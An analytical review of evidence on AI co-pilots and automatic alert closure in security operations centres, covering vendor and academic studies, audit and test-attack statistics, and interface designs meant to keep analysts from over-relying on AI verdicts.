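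But published accounts of the study disagree about the figures. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) attributes the 22% to the first alert and the 29% to the second, the reverse of the table. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) says 86% and 81% of the manual group were correct, which would reduce the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's percentages are more likely to be right because they match its headline. If the magazine's were right, the gap for the second alert could easily be due to chance.

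It also matters whether the AI was ever wrong. The alliance's article and press release mention no error by Dropzone's agent on either alert. Virtualization Review quotes the study as focusing on cases where people must "validate a malicious finding", which suggests that both alerts needed action. If they did, and the agent said so, participants could get full marks by copying its answer. Participants without AI could also get full marks by escalating both alerts, because neither would test whether they could recognise harmless activity.

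The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correct co-pilot helps people reach the correct answer. This benefit matters because about a third of the manual group got each alert wrong. The experiment provides no evidence about what happens when the co-pilot is wrong.

The manual group and the AI group both rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, although the manual group made far more mistakes. This suggests that people's confidence had little to do with how often they were right. Virtualization Review takes the ratings as a sign that participants did not rely too much on the AI, but over-reliance only shows when the AI is wrong.

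The alliance also argues that AI protects analysts from fatigue. Researchers scored each investigation against seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, the score fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. Two investigations are very few for measuring fatigue. The second alert may have been harder to document, and the AI may have supplied some of the steps that people left out.

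Dropzone supported the study and had a stake in the result. The alliance says its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone, a corporate member, had no influence over the content. Dropzone AI (2025) describes the research as both "in partnership with" the alliance and "independent".

### Correcting the AI's account of an incident

Google studied a case in which the AI was often wrong. When analysts finish an investigation, they write a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could write it, with 18 Google security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023.

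The analysts first compared the AI's summaries with those colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found factual errors in 42% of the AI summaries and missing details in 35%. One AI summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it could run, when the first stage had already run. An error like that could make an incident seem less serious than it was.

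Analysts then edited 75 of the AI's drafts. Two colleagues who had not yet taken part compared the edited drafts with the original human-written summaries. Across 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited draft in 77% and the human-written summary in 11%, and rated the rest about equal.

The original human summaries often lacked details, so having the AI collect them and a person remove the AI's mistakes looks like a good division of labour. However, the original writers were doing their normal jobs, possibly in a hurry, whereas the people who edited the AI's drafts were in an experiment and had just read instructions on what makes a good summary. These editors also wrote summaries of other incidents from scratch, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the two judges didn't rate those. The judges said which summary they preferred, but nobody reported how many errors remained in the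 edited ones.

Editing an AI draft took an average of 250 seconds and starting from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants had to correct at least one fact in 59% of the drafts, and some found it tiring to hunt for errors. One said that when the AI made things up, editing took longer than writing the whole summary would have.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes on this task. That would save analysts more time but also give them less reason to read each draft carefully. One participant was also concerned because writing the summary was when they checked that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed every lead. An analyst who only edits might skip that check.

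### Microsoft's evidence from live operations

Experiments are short, so data from working SOCs could usefully add to them. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared the change in average time to resolve an incident at organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with the change over the same period at organisations without it. Three months after adoption, the adopters' average time had fallen 30% relative to the comparison group.

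This method removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a month with fewer attacks, but not the effect of things that changed only for the adopters. An organisation that buys a co-pilot may also hire analysts or reorganise its SOC in the same quarter. Bono and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, say that such unobserved factors prevent them from establishing cause.

Resolution time also says nothing about whether the resolution was correct. An analyst who wrongly closes an incident after five minutes improves the average.

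Microsoft has measured accuracy too, but among IT administrators, who manage accounts and devices. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that the co-pilot made administrators 35% more accurate and 30% faster on average. The administrators' tasks in the trial resemble the lookups in an investigation more than the decision about whether somebody is attacking.

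### Why many SOCs report little value

An article in The Hacker News (2026) reports that only about 10% of SOCs say AI has delivered excellent value and about 19% say good value, while the remaining 71% report "some value or none at all". These ratings are lower than one would expect if co-pilots save a third of an analyst's time.

The numbers come from the 2026 maturity report by SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for assessing SOCs. It surveyed about 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March. Conifers, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, contributed the article. The 71% figure combines SOCs that get some value from AI, and might well buy it again, with SOCs that get none and would not. The article doesn't give the size of each group.

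Conifers blames the disappointing results on AI features in separate products that don't share information. Conifers, which sells connected systems, says the satisfied SOCs tend to have them, but it gives no figures to support this. A simpler explanation is that many of the tools were new. According to the article, the use of co-pilots grew by 145% in a year. If the two years' samples are comparable, more than half of the SOCs with a co-pilot had adopted it since the previous survey. *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes*, a discussion on SOC-CMM's forum, likewise cautions in its introduction that the year-on-year results are "still relatively short term".

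Vendors' surveys are more positive. Kohgadai reports that in Prophet Security's survey of 250 people, 72% of the teams already using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 security workers in the US and UK in August and September 2026. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) and *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) cover the results. Staff were mostly happy with AI's impact and had less repetitive work, but some thought AI could harm their careers.

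The two sets of results are compatible, because a tool can save time on a task without being good value overall. If analysts spend half their day on triage and a co-pilot cuts triage time by 40%, it frees 20% of the day. The SOC then has to subtract the time spent setting up and maintaining the tool, and weigh what remains against the price. Some teams evidently decide the tool isn't worth it. Kohgadai also reports that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them.

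Faster triage may also go unnoticed in a SOC with a large backlog. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production, but more than half of all alerts went uninvestigated. A team with that many uninvestigated alerts could investigate many more and still end each day with a backlog.

Surveys are an even weaker guide to accuracy. Managers can see how long tickets take and what the software costs, but they can count only the missed attacks that someone later discovers.

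### When a co-pilot would reduce missed attacks

Whether a co-pilot makes analysts more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right and on what analysts do when it is wrong. Let a be the share of attacks that the AI recognises. Let c be the share of those attacks that analysts then catch, and w the share they catch when the AI has wrongly called an attack harmless. The analysts' recall with the co-pilot is

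recall = a × c + (1 − a) × w

In Microsoft's phishing trial, Bono planted wrong AI verdicts. Analysts caught roughly 88% of attacks when the AI was right and 54% when it was wrong, compared with about 82% without AI. At these rates, the co-pilot improves recall only if the AI itself recognises more than about 82% of attacks. An AI that recognised 97% would raise analysts' recall to about 87%, but one that recognised 60% would lower it to about 74%. Published tests of triage agents include systems above and below the 82% threshold.

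The threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from phishing emails and planted errors. The values could also change with experience. If analysts check less as they get used to a co-pilot, w will fall, and the AI will have to be better to make up for it. One analyst said "I don't work tickets without the Companion" near the end of the South Florida study.

Measuring a co-pilot's effect on accuracy during normal work would take a very large number of alerts. Suppose analysts miss 20% of attacks by hand and 30% with a co-pilot. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 attacks in each group. If 1% of alerts were attacks, each group would have to handle 29,000 alerts, and someone would have to determine whether each alert was a real attack. At their rate of 108 tickets in three months, the South Florida analysts would need nearly 70 years to handle 29,000. A SOC could get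 an answer much sooner by planting realistic test attacks among its ordinary alerts and comparing how many its analysts catch with and without the co-pilot.

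## When is it safe to let a machine close alerts by itself?

It is reasonable to let a machine close alerts as harmless without human review when attacks among them are so rare that the harm prevented by reviewing them wouldn't justify the analysts' time. How rare they must be depends on the type of alert and how good the reviewers are. A SOC also has to keep checking closed alerts for attacks, since its estimate of how rare they are may be wrong or out of date.

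### The case for closing alerts unread

Bono defends automatic closure with the results of Microsoft's phishing trial. Analysts who saw an AI verdict of "harmless" were much more likely to call the email harmless than analysts working without the AI, even when the verdict was wrong. Bono argues that having analysts review emails the AI has labeled harmless therefore adds little protection and takes time they could spend on suspicious ones.

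The case for automatic closure is stronger when a team has a backlog. According to Fuchs, two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts. Suppose a team reads a random half of its alerts and recognises 82% of the attacks among them, about the rate for analysts working without AI in the trial. It would catch 41% of attacks overall. A machine that wrongly closes one attack in five would miss far fewer attacks than this team does, though more than a careful review of every alert would.

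### What the phishing trial's rates imply

Bono attached wrong "harmless" verdicts to real attacks, so the results can be used to estimate how many detections a SOC would lose by closing alerts marked "harmless" unread. Analysts caught 88% of the attacks that the AI had flagged and 54% of those it had wrongly marked harmless. Other analysts, who did not see the verdicts, caught 83% of the wrongly marked attacks. The table combines these rates. Of the figures in the table, Bono's paper reports only the 70%, and the others are calculated from the paper's rates.

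| What happens to "harmless" emails | Recall if the AI catches 80% of attacks | Recall if the AI catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The machine closes them | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% | 84% |
| Analysts review them and see the verdicts | 70% + 0.20 × 0.54 = 81% | 86% |
| Analysts review them with the verdicts hidden | 70% + 0.20 × 0.83 = 87% | 88% |

With the weaker AI, analysts who review the pile catch more than half of the attacks the AI missed, even when they see its verdicts. With the stronger AI, closing the pile without review lowers recall by only three or four percentage points. Closing it also gives higher recall than a full review by analysts without AI, who catch about 82% of attacks, but only if the AI recognises more than about 93%.

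The 87% is probably too high, because attacks would be much rarer among alerts an AI had marked harmless than in the shuffled queue that produced the 83%. The AI's real mistakes would probably also be harder to spot than planted ones.

Review takes a lot of time too. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are attacks, roughly the share in Microsoft's sample. If the AI catches 80% of the attacks and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, it labels 880 emails harmless, 24 of which are attacks. At the speeds in the trial, analysts who saw the verdicts would need about 26 hours to review those 880 emails and would find 13 attacks. With the verdicts hidden, they would need 35 hours and find 20, but they would also flag about 300 harmless emails instead of 120. Either way, they would spend about two hours reviewing for each attack they found. With an AI that catches 95% of attacks,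 they would spend seven or eight.

Those hours could catch more attacks if a second analyst spent them rechecking the emails that the AI flagged. Analysts wrongly dismissed 12% of the attacks that the AI had correctly flagged. With the stronger AI, that would be about 14 of the 120 attacks, more than twice the six that the AI closed. Rechecking all the flagged emails would take about seven hours. If the second analyst caught only half of the 14, the SOC would catch about one more attack per hour of rechecking.

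Bono's study was too imprecise to show that automatic closure is as safe as manual review. It found no statistically significant loss of recall, even with an AI that catches 80% of attacks, but the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about eight. That range is far wider than the three-point margin Bono had set.

### A rule for when to close

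Let p be the chance that an alert is an attack, and q the chance that a reviewer would recognise it as one. C_review is the cost of a review, and C_miss is the average harm from a missed attack. Reviewing the alert prevents an average of p × q × C_miss in harm. Closing it unread is therefore the better choice when

p < C_review / (C_miss × q)

Suppose a review costs $10 of an analyst's time, a missed attack costs $50,000 on average, and a fresh analyst recognises 80% of attacks. The SOC should then close any alert with less than a one in 4,000 chance of being an attack. If the analyst is tired and recognises only 40%, the threshold doubles to one in 2,000.

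The table gives the average cost per alert, including both the review and the attacks that get through, for a type of alert that is an attack one time in 3,000.

| Choice | Review | Missed attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh analyst reviews | $10 | $3.33 | $13.33 |
| Machine closes | $0 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Tired analyst reviews | $10 | $10 | $20 |

Closing these alerts automatically is better than giving them to a tired analyst but worse than giving them to a fresh one. The threshold rises as analysts tire because their review becomes less useful, not because automatic closure becomes safer. A manager who overloads analysts can therefore make automatic closure look like the right decision when the remedy is a lighter workload.

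The inputs are easy to get wrong. For example, the cost of a review should include the work created when the reviewer escalates a harmless alert. In the phishing trial, analysts without AI flagged 35% of the harmless emails in the pile. If each needless escalation cost another $20, the average review would cost about $17, and the threshold for the fresh analyst would rise to about one in 2,350.

The harm from wrongly closing an alert depends on whether the SOC would get another chance to detect the attack. An intruder who sets off ten alerts may still be caught if the machine closes one of them, but a single alert about an administrator's account could be the only warning.

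The chance of an attack can also vary greatly within a pile. In the earlier example of an AI sorting 10,000 alerts, the "harmless" pile had one attack among 9,500, well below the threshold. But if such attacks always came from one type of alert that made up 500 of the 9,500, the chance for that type would be one in 500. The SOC should then review that type and close the rest.

### Closing some types of alert and not others

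Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' systems, has closed alerts automatically on a large scale. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them.

For each new alert, the software calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same type over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and for all customers. It does the same for alerts about the same user or machine. A model uses these figures to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the new alert, and the software closes the alert if the probability is below a set limit. It might close an alert about network scanning at a company that scans its own machines every night, but keep the same alert open at a company where scans are rare.

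Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%, which they say is less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. They don't specify what the rate is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the alerts that deserved investigation, and these made up 13% of all alerts, as in the data used to develop the system, the software wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts in six months. If it is a percentage of all closures, the number is about 26,000.

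Most of these mistakes probably did little harm, because the same incident usually set off another alert that the software kept open. Turcotte and colleagues know of only two incidents that the software missed entirely. Both happened because analysts had mislabelled alerts and the software learned from those labels.

To measure its errors, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that the software would otherwise have closed. The sample represents every type of alert equally, so that analysts check rare types too. This helps find problems, but it can distort the overall error rate. Suppose the software closes 9,900 alerts of a common type, of which 0.1% are attacks, and 100 of a rare type, of which 5% are. An equal sample of both types would give an error rate of about 2.5%, when the true rate is 0.15%. To correct for this, the company has to weight each type by its share of closures,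 a step that Turcotte and colleagues don't describe.

Sophos also shows analysts a "threat score" beside each alert. If analysts see a low score on the sampled alerts, they may miss attacks they would otherwise have recognised, which would make the measured error rate too low.

Sophos bases its limit for closing alerts on the false-negative rate it will accept. In a test on past data, a limit that closed 34% of alerts had a false-negative rate of 1.5%. Choosing a limit this way is simpler than estimating the harm from every kind of miss, but a single limit treats all misses alike. Under the closing rule, alerts about an administrator's account should have a much stricter limit than alerts about a guest's phone.

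Turcotte and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to manipulate the system, because they would have to keep producing activity that analysts label harmless. However, the customer's own staff may already be producing such activity. If the software has learned from a company's nightly scans to close scanning alerts, it may also close the alerts caused by an intruder scanning the same network.

### Passing uncertain alerts to people

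Some systems classify only the alerts they are confident about and leave the rest to analysts. Turcotte and colleagues tested one called DeepCase on alerts from staged attacks. It left about 8,600 of the 127,000 alerts in each test unclassified, and three-quarters of the unclassified alerts came from attacks. DeepCase caught 93% of the attack alerts among those it classified, but only 67% if the unclassified ones count as misses. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether analysts have time to read the alerts it leaves to them.

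In learning to defer, a program learns which decisions to make itself and which to pass to a person. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed version with an adaptive one. In both, four models first vote on an alert's priority, from "critical" to "normal". The fixed version accepts the vote if at least three models agree, and otherwise passes the alert to an analyst. The adaptive version uses another program to decide when to involve the analyst, and that program adjusts its choices based on the analyst's corrections.

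The researchers used two public datasets to simulate 12 weeks with 400 alerts an hour and one analyst. The table shows the share of critical alerts that ended up with the right priority. The results for the second dataset combine the paper's figures for alerts the deferral program handled and alerts it did not get to.

| Dataset | Models alone | Fixed deferral | Adaptive deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
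| UNSW-NB15 | 84% | 86% | 98% |
| CICIDS2017 | 62% | 60% | 86% |

Jalalvand and colleagues report a 100% result for adaptive deferral on CICIDS2017, but it covers only the 63% of critical alerts that the program handled within the analyst's limited time. The rest kept the priority the models had given them, which was often wrong.

Fixed deferral did no better than the models alone on CICIDS2017, partly because it used much of the analyst's time on harmless alerts. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to risk, because a system can assign low confidence to an alert that hardly matters and high confidence to a wrong verdict on a critical one.

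The number of alerts that adaptive deferral passed to the analyst also fell from 16 to ten an hour on one dataset. On the other, it stayed at 13.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the simulated analyst was always right. The system stores each decision and applies it to later alerts that match, so if a real analyst wrongly labelled one attack "normal", the system could dismiss a whole series of similar attacks. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that several analysts review an alert before the system stores the decision, or that experts regularly audit the stored decisions.

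A system can also require more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA, an agent built by Tsegai and colleagues, works this way. In a test dominated by website scans, it caught far more attacks than simpler agents with a modest increase in analysts' workload. It sent analysts 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the simpler agents.

Another option is to rank the alerts and close none, as Freitas and colleagues do in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization*. Analysts can then go further down the list on a quiet day. But if they never reach the bottom, the alerts there go unread, just as if the machine had closed them, and nobody has decided how much risk to accept.

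### What a random audit can show

The simplest way to look for attacks among closed alerts is to pick some at random and investigate them again. Suppose auditors check 300 closed alerts and find no attacks. If 1% of closed alerts were attacks, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time, so the auditors can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. But a share of 1% would still mean 100 missed attacks a day if the machine closes 10,000 alerts a day.

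If an audit finds no missed attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share of closures that were real attacks is roughly three divided by the number of closures checked. For a machine that closes 10,000 alerts a day, showing that it misses no more than one attack a day would take an audit of 30,000 closures with no misses found, or 5,000 hours of work at ten minutes each. If auditors instead checked 20 closures a day and found no misses for a year, the limit would be about four missed attacks a day, but only if the tool, the network and the attackers' methods had stayed much the same all year.

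Dividing a sample among alert types weakens the result for each type. If the 300 closures came equally from ten types, a clean audit would show only that attacks made up less than about 10% of each type.

An AI can miss a large share of attacks even when very few of its closures are wrong. In the example with one attack among 9,500 "harmless" alerts, 99.99% of closures were correct, but the AI had dismissed one attack in ten. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.99% figure without disclosing a miss rate that would alarm the customer.

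The arithmetic also holds only if auditors recognise every attack they see. If they catch only 54%, as analysts did in the phishing trial when shown a wrong "harmless" verdict, a clean audit of 300 alerts gives a limit of almost 2% instead of 1%. Auditors should therefore not see the machine's verdict. Mixing the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue would help hide it and would keep auditors from expecting every alert to be harmless.

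Auditors can also disagree. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts judged the same 2,000 alerts. One escalated 62% of them, another 24% and another 17%. The same machine could therefore look reckless or safe depending on which analyst audited it. The study probably exaggerates the problem, because its four participants made 13,798 decisions in sessions of about 45 minutes, or one every two seconds or less. A careful audit would allow far more time, but having two people check some of the same closures would show how much the result depends on the auditor.

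Audits should be partly random because attackers can adapt. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) treats the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game, in which attacker and defender each look for the best response to the other's strategy. If a SOC never checks a certain type of alert, an attacker who discovers this can hide among those alerts. Random audits mean the attacker can no longer be sure of going unchecked, but they offer little direct protection. If auditors check 20 of 10,000 closures, any particular alert has a one in 500 chance of being reviewed.

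### Planting test attacks

A SOC can also measure the miss rate directly by planting its own attacks and counting how many the machine closes. If the machine closes five of 100 planted attacks, its true miss rate on attacks like those is probably between 2% and 11%. Finding five missed attacks by random audit, at a rate of one missed attack per 9,500 closures, would take about 47,500 checks.

Airports have long tested their security officers this way. A system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a forbidden item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. Because of the tests, officers also see threats more often, which should help them notice real ones.

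In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million tests taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. In each test, the system planted a threat image in the scan of a bag, which it did for 2.9% of bags. Officers who scored better were also more likely to detect real forbidden items that undercover testers tried to carry through security. This is good evidence that planted tests measure something useful, although an earlier study they cite found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

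Scoring one person reliably takes many tests. With about 100 tests per officer, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers, if the tests weren't too easy. The researchers recommend at least 80% for decisions that affect someone's job, which by their formula would take about 170 tests. A SOC analyst who handled 50 alerts a day, 3% of them planted, would need more than three months to reach 100 tests. A machine is much easier to test because it can classify 100 planted attacks in an afternoon.

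Planted tests are only as useful as the fakes are realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 test images from an airport where officers detected 88% of them. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. Such faults affected 8% of the images on bags and 65% of those on loose items in a tray. Officers who learn to spot the faults could score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

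A fake security alert can look real and still be an unrealistic test, because a real intrusion leaves traces in many logs. If a SOC plants only the alert, an investigator has nothing else to find. Tsegai and colleagues' agents usually dismissed attacks when their searches came back empty, so they would probably dismiss a planted alert too. The SOC would then be measuring how realistic its fake was rather than how well the agents catch real attacks. Carrying out a harmless version of the attack on a real machine avoids this problem but takes more work.

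Test attacks also cover only the kinds of attack that their designers already know. A machine that catches every planted copy of last year's attacks may still close an alert about a new kind. Random audits can reveal attacks that nobody thought to plant, so a SOC has reason to use both methods even though audits are far less efficient.

### Hunting for intruders

Threat hunters search for intruders without waiting for an alert, starting from a guess about what an intruder would do. For example, a hunter might list every mailbox that began forwarding messages outside the company this month and find that one belongs to an employee whose impossible-travel alert the machine had closed. The hunter could then look for other closed alerts with the same features.

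Hunting can find attacks that never set off an alert, which audits of closed alerts and a better triage tool would both miss. In the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied, four of the 11 successful attacks set off no alert. A hunter who finds a compromised machine may also discover many wrongly closed alerts at once, because one intrusion can set off hundreds.

Threat hunters look where they expect trouble, so the number of attacks they find can't be used to calculate the machine's miss rate. A hunt that finds nothing is weak evidence that the machine closed alerts correctly, since the hunter may have guessed wrong about what the intruder would do. Ndichu and colleagues list hunting as Tier 3 work, so it takes the time of a SOC's most experienced analysts. Automatic closure could free some of that time, if the organisation doesn't use the savings to cut staff.

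## Which ways of presenting an AI's findings keep analysts checking?

Asking analysts for their own judgement before they see the AI's verdict has the best experimental support. Showing them evidence that is easy to check has the next best. Fluent explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong verdicts, and confidence scores alone seem to help little. But most of the experiments tested online workers on puzzles or questions about meals, and none followed security analysts for long enough to show whether a design still works after months of use.

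### Evidence before verdict

An evidence-first display shows the logs and lookups in the form an analyst would produce by hand, with the AI's verdict below them. For the Singapore login, it might show the login record, the owner of the internet address, and the line in the company's VPN list that includes that address. The analyst can then check the AI's claim in seconds without repeating the investigation.

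The field evidence comes from the South Florida co-pilot, which at first reported its lookups as text. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts did not accept this text even when it was correct, and that one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. Analysts used the co-pilot on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could produce only text, so analysts could be sure it had not invented the screenshots. In the last four weeks of the recorded period, they used the co-pilot on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

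Those figures measure adoption and don't show whether analysts checked the findings. Analysts had always attached screenshots to their reports, so the change saved them work, and later changes to the report's layout may also have increased adoption. Analysts added their own screenshots on 51 of the 108 tickets, which is better evidence of checking because it suggests they were still looking some things up. However, a screenshot can't show whether the AI searched in the right place.

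Experiments on people outside security support the idea that it matters how easy an AI's output is to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 online workers, described in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

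In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits with the path highlighted, because following a line is much easier than solving a huge maze. The benefit was smaller when the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), which took more effort to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort.

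Investigating an alert is laborious, so evidence that is easy to check should be especially useful in a SOC. But when the AI wrongly calls an alert harmless, its evidence may contain no error as obvious as a path through a wall. If the AI never searched the laptop's logs, every record it displays can be genuine and the verdict still wrong.

### Judgement before verdict

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In a SOC, the analyst would choose "close" or "escalate" before seeing the AI's verdict, and could then reconsider.

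*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence score. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

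| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing improved accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on them than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. Forcing could still be worthwhile in a SOC, where a missed attack usually does far more harm than a needless escalation. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

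Designs that force people to think about an AI's recommendations don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

The closest evidence from security analysts is Bono's phishing trial at Microsoft. Compared with analysts who saw the AI's verdicts, those who never saw them caught more of the attacks the AI had wrongly marked harmless, but also flagged far more harmless emails. The trial didn't test the full design, in which analysts answer first, then see the verdict and can change their answer. Seeing the verdict afterwards might lead them to withdraw some needless flags, but also some correct ones.

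Analysts take longer when they judge a ticket before seeing the AI's draft. One South Florida analyst estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and closed tickets with the co-pilot in a median of 7.6 minutes. At those speeds, working every ticket by hand first would use up all the time saved, but doing so for a random one in ten would add only about 44 seconds to the average ticket. A SOC could also show analysts the AI's evidence and hide its verdict. This would be quicker than working by hand, but the analysts' judgement would then depend on which evidence the AI had selected.

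Forcing designs can also annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not as significantly more mentally demanding. Their task took 15 minutes, and an analyst who has to answer first 50 times a day may be less patient. She may also start choosing "close" without thinking, just to reveal the verdict.

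### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. If a tool rates 100 alerts as 90% likely to be attacks, about 90 of them should be attacks. Analysts can use a calibrated score to decide which alerts are most worth checking.

A score calibrated on test data can be badly wrong in a SOC. Suppose half of the alerts in the test data were attacks. A score of 90% then means an attack is nine times as likely as harmless activity to produce the evidence. If only 1% of the SOC's alerts are attacks, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

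A score can also be too low if attacks become more common. Suppose a tool is calibrated for a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, and it gives an alert a 2% chance of being one. If an intruder breaks in and 20% of alerts are now attacks, the same evidence implies a chance of about 34%, but an analyst who trusted the 2% score would close the alert.

Even an accurate score can encourage the wrong decision. An alert that is "88% likely to be harmless" sounds safe to close. But if a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, closing 100 such alerts costs 120 units for the 12 missed attacks, while escalating them all costs 88. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that the display take these costs into account and recommend escalation whenever the chance of an attack is at least

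t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. If C_false is 1 and C_miss is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir compared three displays on a public set of network records, using logistic regression and random forest detection models. Their total error score counts each missed attack as ten and each false alarm as one.

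| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Verdict only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, with recommendation | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
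| Random forest | Calibrated, with recommendation | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir got these dramatic results without showing anyone the displays. They assumed that analysts would escalate an alert at a score of 50% with the first display, 70% with the second and 9% with the third. A much lower threshold will naturally miss fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Their design also includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those scoring between 45% and 55%, but it had no effect because the 9% threshold already escalated them.

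The simulation shows the value of choosing a threshold that reflects the costs, but it does not test whether a display would persuade analysts to follow its recommendations. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test this, but they have not yet run it. An analyst who followed every recommendation would miss fewer attacks without checking more.

### Explanations

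A fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a verdict, right or wrong, because plausibility is easier to judge than truth. A language model can write a plausible explanation for either kind of verdict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It suggests giving supporting reasons only when a user's trust is low, since that user might otherwise reject good advice.

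The wrong "harmless" verdicts in Microsoft's trial came with plausible reasons. Analysts could see each verdict and its reason together, so the trial can't show how much the reasons contributed to the missed attacks.

Explanations are more useful when they give the analyst something to check. A counterfactual explanation describes what would change the AI's verdict, for example, "If this address were not on the VPN list, I would escalate," so the analyst knows to check the list. Rajhans compared four styles of explanation by having 24 analysts and students each judge four simulated alerts in each style.

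| Style | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence score, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The difference between the two best styles was not statistically significant. Both did better than the plain written reason but took a few more seconds and more effort. When shown only the confidence score, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details.

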